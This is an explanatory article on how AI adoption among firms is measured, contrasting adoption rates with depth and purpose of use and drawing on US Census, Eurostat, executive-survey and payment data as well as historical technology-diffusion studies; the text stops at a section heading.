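# Adoption rate and adoption quality: whether firms use AI for routine tasks or for new products

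## What it means to count a firm as an AI adopter

An AI adoption rate is the share of firms that report any use of artificial intelligence in a given period. Statistical agencies, central banks and consultancies publish such rates. The main official rate in the United States comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. That rate rose from 17.3% of businesses in November 2025 to 24.6% in late September and early October 2026, according to a chart of the Bureau's data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

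Two firms that use AI very differently could both be in that 24.6%. One might be a plumbing wholesaler where three people in the office run their emails through a chatbot before sending them. The other might sell a service that uses a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) to check contracts for small landlords, and would have nothing to sell without it. Both would answer yes when the Bureau asks whether they use AI, so each would count as one adopter.

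The adoption rate measures only how many firms use AI. Adoption quality refers to how deeply those firms use it and for what purpose. Researchers disagree about whether the rate alone makes AI seem more widespread than it is, or less.

### How a rate comes about

Anyone running a survey must decide which firms to ask, what to ask them, what period to ask about and how to weight the answers. Any of these choices can change the result substantially.

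A survey draws its firms from a list called the sampling frame. The BTOS frame includes all US employer businesses except farms, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases New Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data* (2026), so it excludes a self-employed designer with no staff even if she uses AI. The sample is about 1.2 million businesses in six panels, and each panel gets the form every 12 weeks for a year, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve Board note, reports that about 20,000 firms answered each round in late 2025. Most of them were small because most US firms are small, with about 57% having fewer than five employees.

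Surveys that sample firms differently give much higher adoption rates. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* cites a comparison between a Census rate of about 9% and a 72% rate from the consultancy McKinsey, whose convenience sample overrepresented large corporations. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found a rate of 69%.

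Whether a firm counts as an adopter also depends on how the question is worded. Before November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI "in producing goods or services", so the plumbing wholesaler should have answered no. For most of 2026 it asked, "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in any of its business functions?", and any use was enough for a yes. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that since 19 October, after an executive order, the form has said "Super Intelligence or SI" instead, but any use still counts. One person also has to answer for the whole firm, and in late 2025 about 10 to 11% of respondents told the Bureau they did not know.

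That question covers the previous two weeks. A shop that uses a forecasting tool once a year, to order its Christmas stock, is an adopter in December and a non-adopter for the rest of the year. Because the Bureau surveys each firm only every 12 weeks, it may never record the shop as an adopter. The length of the period can also affect the results of worker surveys. Allen reports that in November 2025, about 41% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs, but 35% had done so in the previous week.

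That leaves the weights. In a firm-weighted rate every firm counts once, so a bakery matters as much as a bank. In an employment-weighted rate each firm counts in proportion to its staff. Write *a* = 1 for a firm that says yes and *a* = 0 for one that says no, let *n* be its number of employees, and add up over all *N* firms:

- firm-weighted rate = Σ*a* / *N*
- employment-weighted rate = Σ(*n* × *a*) / Σ*n*

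Suppose an economy has 500 jobs in ten firms, nine with 25 employees each and one with 275. The big firm has 55% of the jobs, which is close to the share held by large firms in the US. By Allen's figures, firms with 250 or more staff are 0.9% of US firms and hold 56.2% of jobs. If the big firm and one small firm use AI, the firm-weighted adoption rate is 20%, because two of the ten firms use it. The employment-weighted rate is 60%, because those two firms employ 300 of the 500 workers.

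The share of people who use AI is different from both figures. If 50 employees at the big firm and 5 at the small one use AI, that share is 55 out of 500, or 11%. An employment-weighted rate includes everyone who works at an adopting firm, even warehouse staff who never use AI.

In practice, weighting by employment raises the adoption rate because large firms adopt more. Willison averaged six rounds of Census data up to early October 2026 and got 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees, against 21 to 24% for the size groups below 50. Weighting would lower the rate if small firms adopted more. If the nine small firms used AI and the big one did not, the firm-weighted rate would be 90% and the employment-weighted rate 45%.

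The real figures spread out much as the toy ones do. For the winter of 2025–26, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, put BTOS adoption at 18% of firms, or 32% with employment weights. The Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, whose respondents are executives, gave an employment-weighted rate of 78% in November 2025. Allen thinks the mix of firm sizes in the samples probably drives a considerable share of the gap between 18% and 78%. It can hardly be most of it. With employment weights on both sides the gap is still 46 points, so a good deal must come from who answers and what they are asked about. (The Atlanta Fed gave its executives a list of seven technologies, robotics among them.)

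### From corn acres to AI users

Economists used percentages like these to track new technologies well before AI. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), a classic study, examined how American farmers adopted seed that yielded some 15 to 20% more than older varieties. In Iowa, the share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed rose from 6% in 1935 to 90% in 1940. In the South, the share rose later and more slowly.

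Griliches fitted the same S-shaped curve, the logistic, to each of 31 states and 132 smaller districts:

*P* = *K* / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bt*))

*P* is the percentage of acreage under hybrid seed at time *t*, *K* is the ceiling it eventually reaches, *b* determines how fast it rises, and *a* (unrelated to the yes-or-no *a* above) places the curve in time. Growth is proportional both to the current percentage and to the gap remaining below the ceiling, so it starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. This let him summarize each area's history with an origin (the date it passed 10%), a slope and a ceiling, and then ask why these differed. Profit explained much of the variation. Seed companies went first to the areas with the biggest markets, and farmers switched faster where they stood to gain more.

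Unlike an AI adoption rate, Griliches's percentage measured acres, so a farmer who tried the new seed on one field added only that field to the total. A later article, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960), compared acres with farmers for Iowa. Almost no farmer planted all his corn with hybrid seed the first time, and most started with a small part of their land. A count of farmers who had tried the seed would therefore have made the change look further along than a count of acres did.

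Acreage combines what economists call the extensive and intensive margins. The extensive margin is whether a farm or firm uses a technology at all, and the intensive margin is how much it uses the technology once it has it. An AI adoption rate measures only the extensive margin. The intensive margin is much harder to measure, in large part because AI has no obvious equivalent of the acre.

The first large count of AI use among US firms came from the 2018 Annual Business Survey, which asked about 850,000 firms about their use of AI in 2017. *AI adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2024) covers five technologies from the survey: machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles. Fewer than 6% of firms used any of them. The rate was higher when weighted by employment, at just over 18%, because most firms with more than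 5,000 employees used at least one.

This survey did ask how intensively firms used AI, but McElheran and colleagues reduced the answers to a yes or no for their main analysis, which gave an adoption rate of 5.8%. Only 2.2% of firms used AI in more than a quarter of their production, and 1.1% were testing it but not yet using it in production. In the raw sample, just 2% of firms reported any AI use. The rate rose to 5.8% after the researchers excluded firms with no usable answer to the AI questions and weighted the rest to match the country's firms by size, age and industry.

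Such figures do not form a reliable trend. According to the studies that Brookings reviews, the BTOS rate in September 2023 was 3.7%, lower than the 5.8% for 2017. Firms almost certainly did not give up AI in the year after ChatGPT came out. The rates more likely differ because the older survey covered a whole year and named particular technologies, while the newer one covered two weeks and asked about AI in general.

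### Depth and purpose

Depth of use, or the intensive margin, covers how many functions and tasks involve AI, how often the firm uses it, what share of the staff use it and how much it costs. The purpose of use is separate from its depth. Routine use applies AI to work the firm already did, such as email, summaries, search or bookkeeping, without changing what it sells. Product use applies AI to create or substantially improve a good or service the firm sells.

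These terms draw on an older distinction in the study of innovation between product innovations, which are new or improved goods or services, and process innovations, which are new or improved ways of producing, delivering or organising work. The formal definitions are stricter, and some cases are hard to place. Routine use by definition leaves the firm selling the same things, so it can lead to a process innovation but not a product innovation. The wholesaler's tidier emails hardly count as a process innovation, but an insurer that rebuilt its claims department around AI would have one, even if it still sold the same policies.

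Depth and purpose vary independently, as four invented firms show:

| | Routine use | Product use |
|---|---|---|
| **Shallow** | Three people at the plumbing wholesaler tidy their emails with a chatbot. | A textbook publisher tries out an AI tutor with 50 pupils, and nobody else at the firm uses AI. |
| **Deep** | Most of an insurer's staff use AI every day in claims, finance, hiring and marketing. Its policies stay the same. | AI does the work that customers of the contract-checking service pay for, and its staff use AI for most other things too. |

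All four firms are adopters. A survey that counted the business functions in which each firm uses AI would rank the insurer far above the publisher. That ranking would be correct for depth of use, but only the publisher has something new to sell. The supplement that the Census Bureau added in November 2025 has the same limitation. It covers 15 business functions, from finance to research and development, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). This improves the measurement of depth, but a yes under "marketing" or "information technology" doesn't show whether a firm uses AI for routine tasks or for new products.

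A real firm can also sit in several cells at once, as the insurer would if it were also piloting a new kind of policy. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, therefore argues for counting applications instead of firms. He defines an application as a combination of a technology, a business function and a purpose, and treats any firm-level figure as an average over a mixed portfolio. Of the 44 recent firm-level studies he reviewed, only four recorded what the firms were using AI for. His argument is hard to fault in principle but difficult to act on. His fullest inventory, with 3,611 applications, covers US federal agencies. He has no comparable census for private companies, and most of the evidence still comes from counting firms.

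A firm's purpose in using AI matters because AI may be a general-purpose technology, meaning one with many uses whose value depends on further inventions by its users. These further inventions are called co-inventions. A firm co-invents when it finds a new application for a technology it did not develop, as the contract-checking firm did with someone else's language model. Hybrid corn also depended on further invention. Griliches called it "an invention of a method of inventing" because breeders had to develop suitable hybrids separately for each area, and southern farmers could do little until someone had developed hybrids for theirs. If AI works the same way, the number of firms with access to it may be a poor guide to how much co-invention has taken place.

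People disagree about how much this matters. Some think adoption rates overstate how far AI has spread, because they count the wholesaler and the contract-checking firm equally and there may be far more firms like the wholesaler. Others think the rates undercount use, because the person who fills in the form doesn't know what colleagues do with AI or doesn't think it worth reporting. A third view is that the wholesaler's emails should not be discounted, since routine uses can pay off too. Which view is right, and for what purposes, depends on whether anyone can reliably tell a routine use from a new product, how deeply adopting firms use AI, how much of that use goes into new products, and whether product uses bring larger gains than routine ones.

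## The case that adoption rates overstate diffusion

If most AI adopters resemble the plumbing wholesaler and very few resemble the contract-checking firm, a report that a fifth of firms use AI could lead readers to think a fifth of the economy is changing, when most of those firms work much as they did before. Castellacci makes the most general version of this argument, building on his point that firm-level figures average over mixed portfolios. He thinks most firms in the statistics have done little more than buy an assistant for drafting emails, and he expects no strong effect on their performance. Surveys that count firms would then show widespread use, but economists would find little gain from it.

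### A sum over applications

Castellacci suggests treating an economy's gain from AI as a sum over types of application. If *n*ₖ is the number of applications of type *k*, and *e*ₖ is the average effect of one of them, the total gain is

*G* = Σ *n*ₖ × *e*ₖ

The adoption rate does not appear in this sum, but splitting up the number of applications brings it in. Let *N* be the number of firms, *r* the adoption rate, *m* the average number of applications per adopter and *s*ₖ the share of applications that are of type *k*. Then

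*G* = *N* × *r* × *m* × Σ *s*ₖ*e*ₖ

A survey that reports only the adoption rate, *r*, leaves out how many AI applications each adopter has (part of depth), what kinds they are (which includes purpose) and what each kind is worth.

Two hypothetical economies have 1,000 firms each. In both, 200 firms use AI, so the adoption rate is 20%, and each adopter has three applications on average. Three rough types are enough for this example, though Castellacci's typology is much finer.

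| Type of application | Yearly gain from each | Number in economy A | Number in economy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with existing office work | $5,000 | 580 | 480 |
| A rebuilt internal process | $100,000 | 15 | 80 |
| A new product | $400,000 | 5 | 40 |
| **Total yearly gain** | | **$6.4 million** | **$26.4 million** |

Economy B gains about four times as much as economy A from the same adoption rate. Even in B, four out of five applications are ordinary office help, so the difference comes from the remaining fifth. If A doubled its adoption rate to 40% with the same mix, it would gain $12.8 million, less than half of B's total.

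The dollar figures are made up, and the result depends heavily on them. If help with office work were worth $50,000 a time instead of $5,000, A would gain $32.5 million and B $48 million, and B's lead over A would shrink to about 50%. The argument therefore requires evidence that a few kinds of use are worth many times more than the rest. It also requires that the gains be to the economy as a whole. If B's new products mainly took customers from other firms in B, much of the $16 million they bring in would be a transfer from those firms.

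Castellacci makes a stronger claim than the calculation requires. He holds that the novelty of an application "determines whether there is an effect at all", because ordinary adoption only reproduces what is already standard. That is plausible for a firm's advantage over its competitors but much less so for the economy as a whole. If every accountancy practice buys the same bookkeeping tool, none gains an advantage over the others, but the bookkeeping still takes fewer hours and clients may pay less.

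He also reclassifies a new application as ordinary adoption once competitors copy it. An economy in which good ideas spread quickly might therefore have few novel applications at any moment and still gain a great deal from AI. The sum can account for this if someone measures the effects, but the share of applications that are new to the market would be a poor substitute for measuring them.

### Why the gains might lie in new applications

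The main theoretical reason to expect such unequal effects comes from work on general-purpose technologies. In *General Purpose Technologies* (1992; journal version 1995), Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe three features of these technologies: many industries can use them, they keep improving, and their improvement makes the users' own research and development more productive. They call the last feature innovational complementarity.

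Electric power was one of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's examples. At the start of the twentieth century, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the installed horsepower in US manufacturing, and by 1930 they supplied over 80%. A steam engine drove a factory's machines through belts and shafts, so the machines had to stand close to the engine, grouped by how much power they needed. Small electric motors let owners place each machine where it suited the flow of work. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, following the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, credited much of the productivity gain to this redesign. A factory that replaced its steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts would have counted as electrified but gained little beyond cheaper power.

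Their model also suggests that markets will produce too few new applications. A firm that invents a good use for the technology enlarges the market for it, which gives the technology's maker more reason to improve it. Other users benefit from the improvement, but nobody pays the inventing firm for these wider benefits, so it invests less in new uses than would be best for everyone. The maker also invests too little, because it can't collect all the value that its customers create. If the two sides deal with each other only through ordinary sales, both innovate "too little, too late". The model doesn't measure the shortfall, and for AI its size may depend on how closely developers work with the firms that buy from them.

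The costs of co-invention are another reason new applications might lag behind adoption. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, studied how large organizations moved from mainframes to client/server systems, which divide the work between desktop computers and networked servers. By the late 1980s the new design looked clearly attractive in theory, and technologists expected organizations to switch quickly. The study followed 12,545 US workplaces that had a mainframe in 1989, close to 60% of the country's large-system users, to the end of 1994 where possible.

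Two of the theories that Bresnahan and Greenstein compared made opposite predictions about workplaces with complicated systems, such as airline reservations or networks of cash machines. One theory implied that these workplaces would switch first, because they had the most problems with the old design, and the other that they would switch last, because they had the most to reinvent. The researchers measured complexity using the software that each workplace ran, including the share of its important programs that its own staff had written.

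The evidence favored the theory that stressed the costs of reinvention. Complex and unusual applications made the change more expensive, and software on the market could not easily reduce the cost. Bresnahan and Greenstein rejected the popular explanations that vendors had locked their customers in and that computer departments had obstructed the change. Hardware had historically taken only a fifth to a quarter of a typical computing center's budget.

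A simple count of adopters would have overstated how far companies had shifted from mainframes to servers. In the early years of the shift, server capacity at corporate data centers grew quickly, but mainframe capacity also kept growing, though more slowly. Many workplaces bought servers long before they could do without their mainframes.

Language models can write software, so they may cut the cost of adapting a general tool to a particular business, which the software of the 1990s could not do. They would probably help less with the other costs that Bresnahan and Greenstein describe, such as those of changing people's jobs and a firm's dealings with its suppliers and customers.

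None of this shows that new applications are worth more after subtracting their costs. The best evidence on that comes from the web and smartphones. In *New Economic Forces Behind the Value Distribution of Innovation*, Bresnahan, Greenstein and Yin (2025) distinguished incremental from novel co-invention. Adding an app to an existing shop is incremental, and it is cheap and fairly safe. A firm that introduces a new kind of service is attempting novel co-invention, accepting high costs and an uncertain outcome in the hope of a large return.

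If incremental changes from a new technology add a few percent to whatever a firm already has, firms should keep about the same relative sizes. Greenstein's column *Private Returns on Technology Adoption* (Digitopoly, 2025) describes how three researchers tested this. They compared the audiences of more than 2,000 US radio stations in 1993 with their online audiences in 2013, and found the expected pattern. Among roughly 100 newspapers, the larger ones gained somewhat more than their proportionate share of online readers.

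The researchers then classified about 2,400 leading websites and apps from 2013. Incremental co-invention accounted for about 6% of the value they observed. Smaller firms outside the sample might have created more of it, but even if all of their value were incremental, the share would stay below 18%. Four media and entertainment industries and retail accounted for 97% of the value from novel co-invention, while healthcare and most of manufacturing had none. Targeted advertising was the largest source. Most firms built an app, according to the column, so the share of firms with one would have been a very poor guide to where the value was.

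These figures strongly support the idea that value can be extremely uneven, but they don't show that routine uses of AI are worth only 6% of the total. A shop's new app changes the service it offers, so many of the incremental cases would count as product uses. A sample of websites and apps would also leave out an office that used the web to cut its own costs. Greenstein says that most attempts at novel co-invention failed, "sometimes spectacularly", and a sample of leading products doesn't include what those failures cost. Finally, the figures measure private value, and some of what an advertising platform earns is money that advertisers used to spend elsewhere.

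### Countries that had the technology but used it less

Earlier technologies offer a precedent on a much larger scale, that of whole countries. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) examines 25 technologies in 139 countries, from the spinning machinery of 1779 to the internet, which it dates to 1983. The paper aims to separate how late each technology reached a country from how much the country used it afterward.

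For each technology and country they followed the amount in use over time, such as the number of telephones or the tonnes of steel made by a particular method, and compared it with the country's income. On a logarithmic scale, the resulting curves have much the same shape everywhere. They rise steeply at first and then flatten. In simplified form,

ln(use) = *I* + *b* × ln(*t* − *τ* − *D*) + terms for income, time trends and other controls

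Here *t* is the year, *τ* is the year of invention and *D* is the adoption lag, the number of years between the technology's invention and its arrival in the country. A longer lag moves the curve to the right. The constant *I* moves it up or down and, after a small correction for the lag, gives the intensity of use. Because a curve bends most sharply soon after the technology arrives, Comin and Mestieri could estimate the lag even where the records started late. They got usable estimates for about 65% of the country and technology pairs.

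The adoption lag averaged 42 years but was shorter for newer technologies, falling from 130 years for spindles to 49 for the telephone and 6 for the internet. With each later year of invention, the lag fell by about 1.1% in non-Western countries and 0.8% in Western ones, so the two groups' lags converged.

New technologies reached poorer countries sooner than older ones had, but those countries used them less, relative to the West, than they had used the older ones. In the fitted trend, non-Western use is 55% of the Western level for a technology invented in 1820 and about 24% for one invented in 1983.

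Comin and Mestieri put these diffusion trends into a model of economic growth. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, and the model reproduced about 75% of this increase. In a simulation where differences in intensity of use stayed at their pre-industrial level, the income ratio in 2000 was almost the same as in 1820. An earlier paper by Comin and Mestieri, covering 15 technologies and 166 countries, attributed around 40% of the variation in income per person between countries to differences in intensity of use.

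The divergence still appears when the model's main assumptions change, but its timing is less certain. The same data could reflect a single drop in relative intensity for technologies invented after about 1860, although a steady decline fits somewhat better. The trend explains only about 11% of the variation among non-Western countries, and the paper does not address why intensity diverged.

The larger difficulty in applying this evidence to AI is that an adoption lag measures when a technology arrives, not the share of firms using it. In Comin and Mestieri's model, intensity depends both on how many producers use a technology and on how much each of them uses. A country where AI had arrived but only 5% of firms used it would therefore already tend to score low on intensity. Their history shows that a technology's arrival is a poor guide to its use, which is close to, but not the same as,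 the claim that the share of firms using AI is a poor guide. Their history also concerns only the amount of use, so a telephone counted once whether its owner ran a new mail-order business on it or called the same suppliers as before.

### What "overstates" would have to mean

Whether adoption rates overstate diffusion depends on what diffusion means. If diffusion is the share of firms that have used AI at all in a given period, an accurate adoption rate can't overstate it, because the two are the same thing.

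Diffusion could instead mean the share of all work that involves AI, the nearest equivalent of Griliches's acres. An employment-weighted rate will normally overstate this share, since few adopters use AI in everything they do, but a firm-weighted rate may understate it. In the ten-firm economy described earlier, 20% of firms used AI and they had 60% of the jobs. If half of the work at those firms involved AI, and work is proportional to jobs, then 30% of all work would involve AI, which is more than the headline rate of 20%.

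Those who think adoption rates overstate diffusion usually define diffusion more broadly, as how far AI has changed what the economy produces and how. The two-economy example is relevant under that definition, but it shows only that the adoption rate is a poor measure of the gain. To conclude that the rate overstates AI's progress, one also has to believe that most real economies resemble A. Castellacci believes they do, and he has some support from surveys in which many adopters use AI in only a few functions.

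An adoption rate that misstates the level of diffusion can also misstate its growth, even if it gets the direction right. If the average gain per adopter stays constant, the total gain rises in proportion to the adoption rate, but if the keenest users adopt first, it rises more slowly. Suppose adoption in an economy of 1,000 firms goes from 10% to 20% while the average gain per adopter falls from $60,000 to $32,000. The adoption rate doubles, but the total gain rises by only 7%, from $6 million to $6.4 million. The rate can also understate growth. If economy A gradually turned into economy B, its total gain would quadruple while its adoption rate stayed at 20%.

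Rankings by adoption rate are more reliable for some technologies than for others. Counting the farmers who planted hybrid corn would almost certainly have put Iowa ahead of the South, as measuring acreage did. But ranking industries by the share of firms with a smartphone app would have almost entirely missed how concentrated the value was.

An adoption rate may overstate diffusion briefly or for a long time. Iowa's farmers soon planted hybrid seed on the rest of their land, so by 1940 the share of farmers using it was close to the share of acres planted with it. In the countries Comin and Mestieri studied, differences in use persisted long after the technology arrived. If AI follows the Iowa pattern, today's adoption rate is an early sign of deeper use. If it follows the other pattern, many firms will stay where the plumbing wholesaler is now. Researchers could distinguish the two by repeatedly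 surveying the same firms about what they do with AI.

Castellacci makes a weaker claim than the strongest form of this argument. He lists composition as one possible explanation for the wide spread of adoption estimates, alongside differences in definitions, samples, weights, dates and respondents. He suggests that it could also explain why studies disagree about AI's effect on productivity. But small measured gains could equally mean that AI has modest effects in every use so far, or that firms are still paying the costs of adjustment and will benefit later, which economists call the productivity J-curve. He mainly argues that averaging over mixed portfolios would be enough to produce the observed results, and that no dataset now in use can rule this out, because none records which applications each firm has. The lack of such data also prevents anyone from confirming the explanation yet.

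He still concludes that advanced economies should worry less about raising adoption rates and more about shifting the mix toward new applications. He recommends that governments support management skills and the redesign of work, since subsidies for AI tools don't address the shortage of either. The older evidence on co-invention costs makes this reasonable to try, but a government that followed his advice today would have no data on whether the mix had changed.

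## The case that adoption rates undercount AI use

Castellacci worries that adoption rates give too much weight to light use, but other economists argue that official rates miss much of the AI that firms use. For two years they mainly criticized the BTOS rate, which was no higher than 10% in September 2025, although surveys of workers found that more than a third used AI in their jobs. That November the Census Bureau changed a few words in its question, and the rate rose to about 17%.

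### A few words in a questionnaire

On 17 November 2025, the Bureau changed the wording of its AI question from "in producing goods or services" to "in any of its business functions". Willison shows that the rest stayed the same, including the examples of AI, such as machine learning and voice recognition.

A government shutdown interrupted the survey just before the change, so some of the increase could be real growth during the gap, but it can't be much. Allen reports that the old rate rose by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September, or about a third of a point a month. Two months at that pace would account for less than one of the seven points.

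The Bureau changed the question after interviewing respondents. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's reasons. Some respondents did not think their business produced goods or services, so they assumed the question did not apply. Others first answered no, then described using AI for hiring, accounting, project management or research and development, or as part of software they already had.

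A law practice that answered no because it doesn't "produce" anything would have misread the question, since legal advice is a service. But a factory where only the accountants used AI would have been correct to answer no.

Interviews can't show how common each case was. The U.S. Census Bureau's plan for testing its AI supplement allowed for at most 30 interviews and gave priority to firms that had already reported using AI.

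Industry figures are also consistent with both explanations. The increases that Allen reports imply that adoption rose from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing and from about 23% to 33% in professional services. Manufacturing had the larger proportional rise, as expected if the old question had correctly left out factories' offices. Professional services gained more percentage points, which fits the idea that service firms had misread the question.

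Accounts of what the U.S. Census Bureau originally wanted to measure also differ. Allen describes the old wording as a deliberately conservative way to capture significant use. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) write in *Mind the Gap* that the Bureau's later explanation suggests it had intended a broader measure all along, but they think its own interviews support the narrow reading. In May 2026 the Bureau contrasted the old question's focus on production with "simple tasks like drafting emails".

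A Census economist who worked on the survey told Ramp that they had opposed the change because the Bureau would no longer be able to follow adoption from 2023 onward.

### What Europe's survey suggests about the United States

The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) treats the new wording as a natural experiment, an event that changes one thing and little else. Most of the firms that the new question added to the count must already have been using AI, because firms did not suddenly start using it that November.

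*Mind the Gap*, by the same five economists, compares the BTOS with a yearly survey coordinated by Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. In 2025 that survey covered 157,000 firms with at least ten employees. It is meant for the head of information technology or, at smaller firms, the owner or managing director. Respondents say whether their firm uses any of eight technologies, including speech recognition, text generation and autonomous robots. Adopters then say which business functions they use AI for.

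In early 2025, 20% of EU firms used at least one AI technology. Among these adopters, 35% used it for marketing or sales, 31% for organizing business processes, 23% for accounting and 21% for production, which is about 4% of all firms. A survey that asked only about production would have missed roughly four out of five adopters.

Across European countries, the share of firms using AI in production is strongly correlated (0.86) with the share using it for any purpose, which is on average five times as large. Bick and colleagues used this pattern to estimate how many US firms used AI for any purpose before the Census Bureau asked. In the first quarter of 2025, 7% of US firms reported using AI in production. If the European relationship held in the US, about 34% were using it for any purpose.

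The new question gave 17%, half the predicted 34%. By the autumn, the US production rate had reached 10%, for which the same method predicts 45.4%. That second prediction deserves little weight because it extends the pattern beyond the data. Even Sweden, the highest in Europe, had a production rate of only 9%. The gap between 34% and 17% still needs explaining.

Bick and colleagues suspect that the undercount comes mainly from how the question is asked. A manager who reads "image recognition" on a list may remember a camera system that the word "AI" would not have brought to mind. The Bureau's two AI supplements, which listed technologies or business functions, found higher rates than its single question. But the supplements also asked about six months instead of two weeks, which alone would raise the rate. Leaving out firms with fewer than ten employees, as Eurostat does, makes little difference.

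Workers may also report more AI use when a survey lists specific tasks. In early 2026, 43% of US workers told Bick and colleagues that they used generative AI for their jobs. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55% had used AI for at least one of 11 tasks named in a March survey, though that survey also defined AI more broadly.

The 7% may also have been too high a starting point. European firms picked production from a list of seven functions, where it appeared with examples such as predictive maintenance and assembly robots. American firms had only one question, so a firm that used AI for marketing might have said yes because it had nowhere else to report it. The US production rate may therefore already have included some office use. If so, multiplying it by the European ratio would count that use twice, and the old question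 would have missed fewer firms than the projection implies.

The St. Louis Fed calls the disconnect between low adoption by firms and high use by workers "mostly illusory". The two rates would be close if 34% of US firms used AI. At the measured 17%, the new wording closes only part of the gap, which affects how much the natural experiment can prove.

### How 18%, 41% and 78% can describe the same months

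Allen compared three AI adoption rates from late 2025: 18% of firms, 41% of workers and 78% of employment.

| Rate | Share of what | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | Firms in the BTOS, each counting once | AI in any business function in the last two weeks |
| 32% | Jobs, using the same survey | The same |
| 41% | Workers | Generative AI for their job |
| 54% | Jobs, using executives' answers | Text generation with language models |
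| 69% | Firms in the executives' survey, each counting once | Any of seven categories of AI |
| 78% | Jobs, using executives' answers | The same |

Employment weights bring the Census rate to 32%, still 46 points below the rate from the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives.

Giving executives a list of technologies may account for up to half of those 46 points. When they could count any of seven categories, including robotics and autonomous vehicles, the adoption rate was 24 points higher than for language models alone. People filling in the Census form could also have counted most of those technologies, but someone who takes "AI" to mean chatbots probably wouldn't have included them.

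The executives' sample also contains many more large firms, but this explains only part of the gap between the two surveys' adoption rates. Firms with 250 or more employees gave 27% of the answers in the executives' survey, against about 2% in the Census survey. Applying the Census adoption rate for each firm size to the executives' mix of sizes gives an overall rate of about 30%, even with the higher Census rates of October 2026. If every firm with 250 or more employees used AI, the rate would be 47%. Both figures are well below the 69% that the executives' survey found without weighting.

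Another explanation is that executives know more about their firms. Yotzov and colleagues, who analyzed the executives' answers, argue that executives are best placed to report AI use. But even if every Census respondent who answered "do not know" worked at a firm that used AI, the Census adoption rate would rise only from 18% to about 29%. Some respondents may also be wrong without knowing it.

Germany offers a better test, because both surveys there list technologies and Eurostat's is aimed at people who should know whether their firm uses AI. Yotzov and colleagues found that 65% of German firms used AI, while Eurostat's survey found 26%. Danish evidence also suggests that ignorance of AI use is not widespread. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) found that workers' reports of AI use closely matched what firms reported.

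Bick and colleagues suspect that the executives' survey overstates adoption. It included too many large firms, and it asked executives about their own use of AI before asking about their firm's, which may have led some to count their own use as the firm's. Allen adds that senior leaders may feel pressure to say their firms use AI.

The 41% counts only people who use AI themselves, so it should be lower than the share of jobs at adopting firms. It is lower than the executives' 54% for language models but higher than the Census survey's 32%. If both surveys covered the same people and every firm's answer were complete, the 41% could not exceed the 32%, because anyone who used AI at work would work for an adopting firm.

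The worker survey isn't limited to private businesses, and it sets no time limit on use. But even the share of workers who had used generative AI in the previous week, 35%, is higher than 32%. Some of these workers are probably at firms that reported no use. This is better evidence of an undercount than the executives' 78%, because it doesn't depend on an unusual sample of firms.

### Counting payments

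Payment records don't depend on what a survey respondent knows or how they read a question. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, counts a customer as an AI adopter in any month it pays for an AI product or service. The rate was 46.6% in December 2025. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that it had reached 55.9% by September 2026, in a sample of more than 85,000 businesses.

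The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this as more than half of "all businesses", but the names of the data series refer to "Ramp Businesses". The data cover only firms that chose to become Ramp customers, which excludes, for example, a hairdresser who pays every bill from an ordinary bank account. Firms that buy new finance software are probably also more willing than most to buy AI.

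Ramp's data also leave out its customers' use of free tools and of AI features built into other software, and Ramp thinks it undercounts Google's Gemini, which many firms get with their office software. The index could therefore understate adoption among Ramp's customers while far overstating it for the country. It can also overcount those customers, because a firm that pays for a subscription nobody uses counts as an adopter.

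Between December 2025 and September 2026, Ramp's adoption rate grew by about a fifth and the Census rate grew by about a third, from 17.7% to 23.8%. Ramp's earlier complaint that the Census rate "refused to budge" is no longer true.

### The latest official rates

In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0% of US employer businesses used AI, according to Kent Applied's table of Census data. This was the second survey round to use the term "Super Intelligence". The Census Bureau also replaced the examples in the question, which now include product design, customer service and quality control. The new examples could remind respondents of uses they would otherwise forget, but the new name could confuse them.

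The rewording has had little visible effect on the rate so far. In the first two reworded rounds, the rates were 2.4 and 2.6 points higher than when the same firms last answered, 12 weeks earlier in the summer. In the three rounds before the rewording, the equivalent increases were between 2.1 and 3.2 points. The share of firms that don't know whether they use AI has risen to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), but nobody has established that the new name caused the increase.

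Eurostat's 20% is much older, since firms answered in the first quarter of 2025. The EU rate was 8% in both 2021 and 2023, then 14% in 2024. National rates range from 42% in Denmark to less than 10% in Poland and Romania. In 2025 Eurostat also added the generation of pictures, video and sound to the list in its question, so a firm that already used AI, but only to make pictures for its advertisements, would have been counted as an adopter for the first time that year.

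Nobody should read 25% and 20% as an American lead of five points. The dates, the sizes of firm and the questions all differ.

### What a wider question lets in

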